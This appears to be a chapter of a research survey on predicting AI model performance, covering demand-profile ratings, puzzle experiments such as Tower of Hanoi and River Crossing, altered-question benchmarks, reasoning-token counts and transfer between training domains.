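On familiar tasks, where the predictor had been fitted to other questions of the same kind, the ratings ordered questions no better than the trained Llama model did. They did better on questions unlike those used to fit the predictor. The hardest test, which left out whole benchmarks, is also the closest to an evaluator's real problem, because when only individual tasks are left out, they often come from the same benchmarks as familiar ones. In that test, the ratings ordered five or six more pairs of questions in every hundred correctly than the Llama model did, and their calibration error was about a third as large.

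The advantage was much smaller for reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the ratings' AUC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unseen benchmarks, where the trained Llama model scored 0.74. For o1, the ratings' AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the Llama model, although the ratings were still far better calibrated. This matters because most leading models since then have been reasoning models.

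Zhou and colleagues give two explanations for the decline. The first is that the benchmarks cover few of the possible combinations of demands, so a new benchmark often has combinations that were not in the predictor's training data. Six levels on each of 18 scales allow about 100 trillion profiles, and the study had 16,108 questions. The second is that there were too few very hard questions to show where the best models start to fail. The team expects broader coverage to make predictions on new benchmarks as accurate as those on familiar tasks, but has not yet shown this. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the shortage of hard questions is probably worse for them.

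Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, says in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is the AUC for forecasts of GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, and the figure for unseen benchmarks is lower. An AUC of 0.88 also does not mean that 88% of forecasts are correct.

### What benchmarks and averages hide

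The demand profiles also show that many benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest or their designers claim. A good test of logical reasoning should include questions that require different levels of logical reasoning and little of any other ability. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks fail one of these conditions. A set of civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on almost every other ability they rated. The "reasoning" part of LiveBench has the same problem. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, which test reasoning about time, cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't show how a model's performance changes as such problems get harder.

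Two benchmarks described as testing reasoning may have little in common. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on another. Such differences may help explain why *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more closely than benchmarks of different ones.

Average scores can hide differences between models in the same way. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, answered 70% of the questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost 30 times as large, answered 68%. But large models generally had more knowledge, while reasoning models, even small distilled ones, were better at logical and quantitative reasoning. The two models' nearly equal averages would therefore be little help in choosing between them for a legal or mathematical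 task.

The reasoning models were also better at picking out relevant information and at understanding other minds. This suggests that whatever improved their logic also helped with less obviously related tasks, although only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds.

### Thirty-five kinds of mathematical ability

ADeLe puts all knowledge of mathematics, logic and computer science on one scale, so a model that is good at algebra and bad at geometry would get a single rating in between. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divides mathematics alone into 35 abilities. Some are areas of knowledge, such as algebra and geometry, and others are ways of thinking, such as solving problems in several steps. A language model marked which abilities each question requires, and experts checked a tenth of the marks. The marks are yes or no, while ADeLe's ratings are levels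 on a scale.

The team tested 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks. It then used an item response model with many abilities to give each model a score between 0 and 1 for each ability. A question from another benchmark has no test results from which to estimate its difficulty, so the team assumed the same difficulty of 0.5 for all such questions. Each ability then contributes

required × (ability − 0.5)

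where "required" is 1 or 0. If a model has 0.8 in algebra and 0.4 in geometry, a question that requires both contributes +0.3 and −0.1. A neural network combines the 35 contributions into a probability of success.

Zhang and colleagues estimated abilities from one benchmark and used them to predict individual answers on another. The abstract reports mean AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86, but the results section reports 0.77 to 0.81. Within a single benchmark, the range was 0.80 to 0.89. The method also reached 0.77 to 0.79 within physics, chemistry and computer science, using new lists of abilities.

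The AUC is calculated separately for each model, so a good result can't come merely from knowing which models are strong. A good result shows that the marks help predict which questions will be hard for a given model. But the study compared its method only with very weak alternatives. Two gave the same forecast for all of a model's questions, which guarantees an AUC of 0.5, and the third guessed at random. We therefore don't know whether 35 abilities predict better than a simple estimate of each question's difficulty. Transfer between these benchmarks is also an easier test than ADeLe's, because all three contain mathematics and one is a harder version of another.

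Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a model's ability scores are similar across benchmarks. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in every benchmark. Across pairs of benchmarks, the models' scores for the same ability had a median correlation of 0.66. This is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it seems, because a model that is better at mathematics in general would score higher on every ability in every benchmark.

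### Do human scales fit AI systems?

ADeLe's levels depend on how many people could answer a question, but an ability that few people have may be common among models. Zhou and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They drew on research into animals and AI as well as human psychology, and left out abilities such as working memory and processing speed, which they consider less informative about machines. They also argue that a scale should be judged by how well it predicts success.

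The scales vary in quality. If a scale fits, a model's success rate should fall steeply as the demand rises. It does for attention and for knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The curves are much flatter for knowledge of social sciences, so the rating predicts a model's success less well. This is probably because a history fact that very few people know may appear many times in a model's training data, so the model can answer a question with a high demand rating. Ability inversion, in which a model does well at advanced work and badly at counting, would cause the opposite error, where the model fails a question with a low demand rating.

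The scales also stop at level 5, but the best models still answer many level 5 questions correctly, so some of their estimated abilities are above 5. These estimates depend partly on the curve's built-in assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, which a rater would apply only to questions already rated 5 or above.

### Models as raters

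GPT-4o's ratings may be wrong if it misinterprets a question. To check them, five of the study's authors rated 900 questions, with three rating each one. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with these final ratings averaged 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. Before their discussion, the human raters' agreement with one another was slightly lower, at 0.83.

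An average of 0.86 leaves room for many one-level disagreements, because on a six-level scale the standard formula gives about 0.83 to two ratings that are one level apart. A one-level error can matter a lot when the demand is close to the model's ability.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and the ratings predicted its results better than any other model's. That could be because its ratings reflect its own weaknesses, but the two predictors that used only the text also did best on GPT-4o, which suggests that its results are simply easier to predict.

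Zhou and colleagues accept that there are no true levels to check the ratings against, and they don't treat human judgment as the standard either. Their main defense is again that the ratings predict success, including on benchmarks the predictor has not seen. This is good evidence that the ratings contain useful information, but it doesn't show that each scale measures the ability it is named after. A rating for logic could predict success just as well by tracking some other feature of hard questions. They report that as few as six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set, so many of the ratings must overlap.

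### When strengths make up for weaknesses

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They expect the model to fail because its second ability is two levels too low. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the model should succeed, because its abilities add up to four levels more than the demands.

Whether they are right depends on the task. Good reasoning can make up for a forgotten formula, but it can't tell you what year an obscure politician took office. The trained predictor, a random forest, doesn't have to apply one rule to all tasks. It can learn from past results that high knowledge demands lead to failure in some combinations of demands and not in others, as long as it has seen enough examples of each. It has to extrapolate to unfamiliar combinations, which may be one reason its accuracy falls on new benchmarks.

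The method of Zhang and colleagues allows some compensation. Its neural network never lowers the forecast when a contribution rises. If algebra is added to the requirements of a geometry question, and the model's algebra score is 0.8, the contribution from algebra rises from 0 to 0.3. The forecast then stays the same or goes up, even though an extra requirement can't make the question easier.

### Properties missing from the list

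A demand profile covers only what its rubrics describe. ADeLe's first version applies to text and leaves out vision, robotics and navigation. Few of its questions involve acting over many steps. The expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* requires reacting to new events and asking the user for clarification, and none of the 18 scales directly covers either. Zhou and colleagues present the list as a starting point and invite others to add scales, including ones for safety.

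Forecasters could take the same approach to long tasks, using properties that are easier to record than mental demands. The time a task takes a human is not enough on its own to predict an agent's success, because agents do worse on messier tasks. A test made up mostly of tidy tasks therefore overstates how good models are at real work.

A portfolio of properties could include the cost of the labor, the time the job takes in its normal setting, what a client would pay for the result, and how much information a person had to give an AI while they worked on it together. Forecasters would check which properties help predict success, then look at the tasks with the worst predictions to find out what is missing.

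The combined cost of human and AI labor could serve as the main measure. If a programmer who earns $80 an hour spends three hours on a task and uses $40 worth of AI, the task costs $280. This measure is more practical than human time, because few skilled people now want to spend days on a programming task without AI. It can also account for teams and for differences in skill, as experts charge more per hour. But the cost of a task falls as AI gets cheaper, even if the task stays the same, so forecasters would need to keep separate sets of tasks for different dates and avoid mixing their costs.

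Rating tasks on more properties also makes a forecast harder to check. Most people have some idea of how long real jobs take, so they can tell whether a test contains too many short tasks, but they have no similar sense for a list of eight numbers. However long the list is, two versions of a problem with the same numbers will get the same forecast, even if a small change in wording makes the model fail one of them.

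## Experiments with matched puzzles and altered problems

Two existing tasks may differ in ways that no rating scale covers, however carefully evaluators apply the scales. Researchers can reduce these differences by building the tasks themselves. They can set the number of moves in a puzzle, change one detail of a question, or test a step both alone and inside a longer task.

### A hundred moves in one puzzle and four in another

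*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the best-known experiment of this kind, came from Apple and tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

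In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two, the shortest solution has 11 crossings.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked each move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11. On a ten-disk tower, its first mistake often came around move 100, while in River Crossing it came after about four moves.

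Success fell as the number of required moves grew within each puzzle, but the number of moves did not predict success across different puzzles. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves, yet consistently failed other puzzles that need about ten.

In this design, the prompt gives all the rules, so the solver needs no outside knowledge, and the answer format, scoring and token limit are similar for every puzzle. But two puzzles with equally long solutions can still differ in how many options the solver has at each move, how many of those lead to a dead end, and how often the puzzle appears in training data.

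### Output limits, impossible puzzles and search

Shojaee and colleagues drew the bolder conclusion that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew past it, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiment's design had caused the apparent collapse.

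One objection was that the full solutions were too long for the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, but a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some outputs included a statement that the model was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that this is well below the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway.

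That explanation doesn't fit the errors very well. A model that stops early to save space should write correct moves until it stops, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the tower in stages of only a few moves each, and it still began to fail at about eight disks.

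Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so no model could have solved it. Apple's team removed those cases from a revised version of the paper. The objection doesn't apply to the failures with three pairs, because that puzzle has a solution.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires 197 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although five pairs need only 11 crossings. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without separating any actor from their agent. In a boat for three, the solver has to split pairs up, and most ways of doing so break the rule. The number of moves can therefore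 be a poor measure of difficulty, even within one puzzle.

Lawsen makes a similar point about Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule determines each move and the solver never has to search. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the three-pair River Crossing has far fewer possible sequences of moves than an eight-disk tower. They suspect that River Crossing is hard because large examples of it are rare on the web. But the number of possible sequences hardly matters to a solver who knows the rule. Familiarity and search are also difficult to separate, since a solver who knows a puzzle well may not need to search.

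Apple's team tried to separate finding a method from carrying it out by including an algorithm in the prompt. Models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before on Tower of Hanoi and on Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. This is good evidence that the difficulty in Tower of Hanoi was carrying out a long procedure. It is weaker evidence for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm provided was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding the solution.

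Models did much better when they could write a program. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, and most succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that this provides no evidence about a model's own reasoning, just as a student who uses software in a calculus exam hasn't shown an ability to integrate by hand. For an evaluator, writing out the moves and writing a program that prints them are different tasks, and which one matters depends on whether the system will have tools when people use it. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), leading models got about 1% of very long chains of reasoning right without tools and 88% when they could run code.

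Both sides of the dispute agree that solution length is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model. The evidence for a fundamental barrier to reasoning is much weaker, partly because performance can collapse sharply for ordinary reasons.

### How small errors produce a collapse

If every step carried the same risk of a mistake, as in the constant-risk curve for METR's tasks, a model that is right 99% of the time on tasks of one length would be right 98% of the time on tasks twice as long and 96% on tasks four times as long. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that real results fit this pattern badly. They propose that tiny errors in how the model picks out the relevant parts of the text build up as the text grows, and that the model writes something wrong once the total passes a threshold.

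Their formula has two parameters. One is a noise rate, r, and the other is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. When the second parameter is 2, the formula for a task of length c becomes:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

If accuracy is 99% at some length, this formula gives 68% at twice the length and 25% at four times. It fitted most results from tests of three models with about 200,000 prompts on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and reversing lists, though it failed completely in one case. Success at one length may therefore reveal little about a task twice as long, but a steep fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning.

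Both parameters also change with the model and the prompt, so two tasks of equal length can have very different success rates. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about small models trained on puzzles like Apple's. It identifies three limits on what the models can learn: the length of the solution, the number of possible moves, and how much of the puzzle each move affects.

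### Newer models on puzzles of equal difficulty

Researchers can also match puzzles by level of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tried to align the levels of nine puzzles so that level 4, for example, would be equally demanding in each. Different models led on different puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4 of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 of the Rubik's Cube. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, while most of the other models began to fail at level 3. But the researchers relied on their own judgment to decide which levels were equally hard, so mismatched levels could explain part of the pattern.

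*PetriBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, tests reasoning about systems that change from one state to another. The better of two models on one type of question was sometimes the worse on another. At the hardest level of one type, Grok 4.6 answered 71% correctly and Claude Opus 5 answered 55%. At the hardest level of another, Opus answered about 91% and Grok 54%. Several weak models also scored about 50% on the second type, so Grok may have been doing little better than guessing. Mismatched difficulty levels can't explain a reversal in which model does better, because both models faced the same levels.

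### The same problem with a small change

A problem and a slightly altered copy of it are about as similar as two tasks can be. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 did much worse on familiar tasks when the usual rules were replaced with unfamiliar ones, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10.

The most thorough recent test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), uses much smaller changes. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question has three variants with changes to names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image, intended to keep the skill and difficulty the same. The benchmark has 136 of these four-question families. At least three out of four people solved the original question in each family, usually in about a minute.

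Eighteen models attempted every question six times. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They averaged 86% on the strict score, which is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

The strict score is very sensitive to occasional mistakes. If a model is right on c of its six attempts at a question, the chance that four attempts picked from the six are all right is:

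C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. Six correct attempts give 15/15, or 100%, and five give 5/15, or 33%. To score a family, one multiplies the results for its four questions. One mistake in 24 attempts therefore lowers a family's score from 100% to 33%.

Even so, 86% is higher than it would be if mistakes were random. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get 16 in a row right about 61% of the time. The real models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions, much as GPT-5 always failed some of METR's two-hour tasks and always solved others.

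The mistakes were only weakly concentrated in certain families of questions. For the 12 best models, the correlation between questions in the same family was between 0.09 and 0.20. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 94% chance of getting a question right four times out of four. If we treat these figures as ordinary correlations, its success on one question raises the chance of success on another in the same family from 94% to at most 95%, while a failure raises the chance of failure on the other from 6% to between 15% and 25%.

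An evaluator can therefore expect Gemini 4 Carbon to succeed on the sibling, but mainly because it succeeds on nearly all of these questions, and its success on the first adds almost no evidence. A failure is more informative, but it rarely means that the model lacks the skill. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistake had mistakes on just one of the four questions.

Different models often failed the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Across all 18 models, that question was answered wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three drew only 11 wrong answers combined. Something about that question was hard for models, although the researchers had checked that it was clear and followed the same logic as the others.

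The design keeps the intended skill constant but can't guarantee equal difficulty, even for people, who attempted only the original questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it. This makes the questions harder for models than typical easy questions, and it may have favored variants with a peculiar trap, which would make siblings look less alike. Some traps relied on the question's familiarity. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the well-known version of a question, or accepted a false assumption, instead of noticing what had changed.

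The questions also show that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models, and vice versa. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Model accuracy was among the lowest on counting objects and reading text in images, two of the easiest skills for people. Across 19 narrow skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The researchers chose questions that made models fail, so this correlation may not hold for ordinary questions.

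People have trouble with altered problems too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the correct answer changed. The changes led people and models to make similar errors. People who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, so their errors were not just lapses of attention. Inconsistency between near-identical problems therefore doesn't by itself distinguish AI systems from people.

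### A skill alone and inside a longer task

Evaluators often test skills separately and hope that a system with all the right skills can do the whole job. If a task needs five steps and the system succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the task 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time, assuming the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the completion rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no two failures ever fall in the same task, to 90%, if the failures always happen together. Repeating the separate tests can't narrow this range. A system that notices its mistakes can also repair some of them. If it repairs half, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and five independent steps together succeed 77% of the time.

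An average over the steps can hide a weak one. Suppose four steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 60% of the time. The average is 91%, slightly better than in the first example, but the whole task succeeds only 58% of the time. Making the four good steps perfect would raise this to 60%, while raising the weak step to 80% would give 77%. The whole task can't succeed more often than its weakest step unless the system can avoid that step or recover when it fails.

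In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found weak steps like this in Apple's puzzles. They gave each model the best strategy and the current position, and asked for one move at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini got no move wrong in more than 8% of attempts, even with 12 disks and 4,095 moves. Checker Jumping with 12 checkers of each color needs only 168 moves. The model got most of them right almost every time, but got a few wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 checkers of each color.

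Asking a model for each move several times and taking the majority answer helps with random mistakes but not with consistent ones. With three votes, accuracy on a move that the model gets right 92% of the time rises to 98%. If the model gets a move right 40% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong move, voting lowers its accuracy to 35%. o4-mini never solved Checker Jumping with 13 checkers of each color by voting on single moves, but it solved 76% of those puzzles when it also planned eight moves ahead at uncertain points.

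A step can therefore be easier in context than alone. Earlier work more often found that models do worse on a combined task than their success rates on the parts would predict. Pushkin and Abbé call this a compositionality gap, a term from research on questions that combine two facts. Their design isolates the effect of context unusually well, because it varies the amount of surrounding context while keeping the rules, the strategy and the individual moves the same. The difficult moves mostly differed between models, so finding them for one model doesn't show where another will fail.

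Real jobs are harder to divide into identical parts. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen models' scores on separate benchmarks with how well they carried out seven operations while helping customers of a simulated bank. The benchmarks covered seven skills, including reasoning and finding relevant information. The operations included planning, choosing the next action and recovering from errors.

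The benchmark scores helped predict performance on all seven operations, even when the researchers fitted the predictions without any models from the same company. But there were large exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on all seven benchmark skills (71 to 66 in reasoning, for example), but Sonnet scored higher on all seven operations in the bank tasks, including 58 to 40 in choosing the next action.

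Guo and colleagues attribute such gaps to the difference between having a capability and using it. They may be right, but the benchmarks and the bank tasks test different operations. The benchmarks tested reasoning with difficult exam questions, for instance, and answering those has little in common with deciding whether a customer has passed an identity check. The tests alone can't show whether Gemini failed to use a skill it had or lacked a skill that the benchmarks didn't measure.

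Keeping track of a changing situation seems to be one such skill. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents scored lowest on parts of workflows where they had to infer information missing from the instructions, track many items at once or respond to changes. Many benchmark questions put everything the model needs in the prompt, so they can't reveal this weakness.

### Reasoning tokens as a measure of cost

An evaluator can count the reasoning tokens a model writes instead of the number of moves or the time a person takes. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues found that people tend to take longer on problems for which reasoning models write more tokens. This held within and between types of problem, which suggests that token counts partly reflect what makes problems demanding for both people and models.

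The River Crossing results support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most tokens on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, and far fewer on puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. Token counts therefore reflected difficulty far better than the number of crossings did. But the model also failed most often on the puzzles where it used the most tokens.

In Apple's experiments, the model used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, then fewer once they were too hard. It could therefore use the same number of tokens on a fairly easy puzzle that it solved and on a much larger one that it got wrong.

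Models that use about the same number of tokens can also differ in how often they succeed. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between AI agents that operate computers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna each used about 450 million tokens. Sol passed 24.5% of the tests at a cost of about $2,165, and Luna passed 19.8% at a cost of about $86.

Models can also get similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 49% when partial progress counted, but GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 tokens and Opus about 150,000. Such comparisons between companies are rough because companies divide text into tokens and report reasoning in different ways. Within one company, a higher count can be a sign of a weaker model. On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Luna wrote over seven times as many reasoning tokens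 as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its strict score was 26%, compared with Astra's 92%.

A better-controlled comparison keeps the model and the questions the same and changes only how much the model reasons. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 98% to 55%. The score fell only from 70% to 67% on questions about images, where more reasoning rarely helps if the model misjudges what is in the picture.

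The benefit of extra effort also depends on the model. At the hardest level of one type of question in *PetriBench*, increasing the effort from medium to extra high raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy from 27% to 55%, but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's only from 0% to 4.5%. If an evaluator gives a model the same token budget for two tasks, that budget may far exceed what one task can use and be far too small for the other.

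## Training on one task and testing on another

Only an experiment can show whether skill at one task produces skill at another, however strongly the two correlate. Researchers train one copy of a model on task A, then compare its performance on task B with that of a copy that didn't receive this training. The copies start out identical, so any difference on B too large to be chance must come from the training.

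The raw gain on B is hard to interpret, because some tasks are much easier to improve than others. It helps to compare it with what the same amount of training on B would have achieved:

relative transfer = gain on B from training on A / gain on B from equal training on B

Suppose a model scores 40% on B. After training on A it scores 46% on B, while a copy given the same amount of training on B scores 60%. Relative transfer is (46 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.3, so training on A raised the score on B 30% as much as training on B did. A negative value usually means training on A made the model worse at B. Few studies report this ratio, but anyone can calculate it from the scores if the study also trained a copy on B.

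Experiments of this kind are older than today's language models. *Taskonomy* (2018), for example, measured how well training transferred between 26 vision tasks, such as recognizing objects and estimating depth.

### Mathematics as the training task

Besides reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

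Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used both methods to train copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on nothing but mathematics problems. The table shows average scores in percent:

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
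| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The two copies ended up almost equally good at mathematics, but imitation damaged other skills. Both copies started with a programming score of 29.7%, which fell to 21.9% after imitation and rose to 40.6% after reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 released models. They suggest that imitation changes how a model writes more than reinforcement learning does, so the model forgets more.

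Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a planning benchmark on which scores rose from 10.7% to above 65% with both reinforcement learning and imitation. Without ACPBench, the average rose from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% with imitation.

The study didn't train copies on the other tasks, so relative transfer can't be calculated. Huan and colleagues instead divide the improvement on other tasks by the improvement in mathematics, so a model that learned little mathematics can score high. A copy that imitated answers without long written reasoning raised its mathematics average by less than five points but scored 741.5 on this index, compared with 79.6 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

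Later work has weakened the contrast between the two methods. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model to imitate about 20,000 long mathematics solutions. Its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3% after one pass through the data, consistent with Huan and colleagues' findings, but rose to 68.9% after eight passes. Its programming score fell from 37.5% to about 15% early in training, then reached 55.1% after eight passes. Stopping at the low point would have suggested that training on mathematics harms programming.

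Ren and colleagues also trained a copy on about 20,000 programming solutions, so relative transfer can be calculated in both directions. It was 0.60 from mathematics to programming and 0.89 from programming to AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. These values depend on which test is used and how long the copies have been trained. On MATH500, an easier set of mathematics problems, relative transfer from programming was 1.03, because both copies scored about 95% and had little room to differ. After one pass through the data, the copy trained on programming was one point worse at programming than before training, while the copy trained on mathematics was 4.5 points better. Relative transfer from mathematics to programming was therefore −4.5, even though training on mathematics had improved programming.

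The amount of training data also affects transfer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at each problem, while imitation uses one solution. In their experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on 12 general reasoning tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. Imitating one correct solution per problem produced a lower average. Imitating about 39,000 correct solutions nearly matched reinforcement learning, and adding about 98,000 incorrect ones, which may still contain useful steps, made the results about equal.

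Their best mixture of solutions even beat reinforcement learning. However, 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that imitation can succeed without it. Imitation also doesn't always match reinforcement learning. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), where models learned to find counterexamples, reinforcement learning raised the score on school arithmetic from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone resulted in 82%.

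### Skills that gain from training elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics and five other domains. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each copy on 3,000 problems from a single domain.

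Models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains. They improved substantially at logic, reading tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) only after training on the same kind of problem. Even in mathematics and programming, training in other domains raised scores much more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

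Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found an even more lopsided pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 problems from each of four domains. Their scores give these values for relative transfer:

| Trained on | Tested on mathematics | Tested on science | Tested on logic | Tested on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Science | 0.81 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
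| Logic | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Puzzles | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Training on logic problems, in which the model has to work out who is lying, improved performance on mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for logic. A table of correlations can't show this asymmetry because correlation is symmetric. The result also fits poorly with a purely deep or purely contingent explanation of why benchmark scores rise together.

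The gains on the science questions may come more from learning how to answer than from learning science. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The model started at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The copies trained on mathematics and logic finished at 20% and 22%, still below guessing.

The mathematics gains have a similar problem. The model scored about 40% on MATH500 before training and between 58% and 66% afterward, depending on the training. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the same starting model on the same problems and got 71.6%. Prompting and sampling choices can apparently affect the score more than the training does.

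Yin and colleagues dealt with this better by examining the errors. They trained copies of a model on either 5,000 mathematics problems or 5,000 open-ended chat requests. A program checked the mathematics answers, while a second model, trained on human preferences, scored the chat replies. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 79.8% after training on mathematics and to 79.2% after training on chat, a relative transfer of 0.93. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer reasoning mistakes, since badly formatted answers had made up only 1.8% of the total before training.

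In the other direction, training on mathematics had a relative transfer of only 0.45 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation. The reward explains part of the shortfall, because a program that checks final answers can't score how helpful a reply is, just as it can't score METR's judgment tasks. But when the preference model scored the mathematics answers too, relative transfer rose only to 0.53, so most of the shortfall came from the mathematics problems.

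Researchers disagree about which domains make good training material. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen3 model, each on 1,000 questions from one of six domains. Training on tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 percentage points, and training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Cheng and colleagues had found that training on other domains improved simulation little. The teams used different base models, and the smaller model started with much lower simulation scores, so it may have had easier improvements left to make.

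### Agents, and training that does harm

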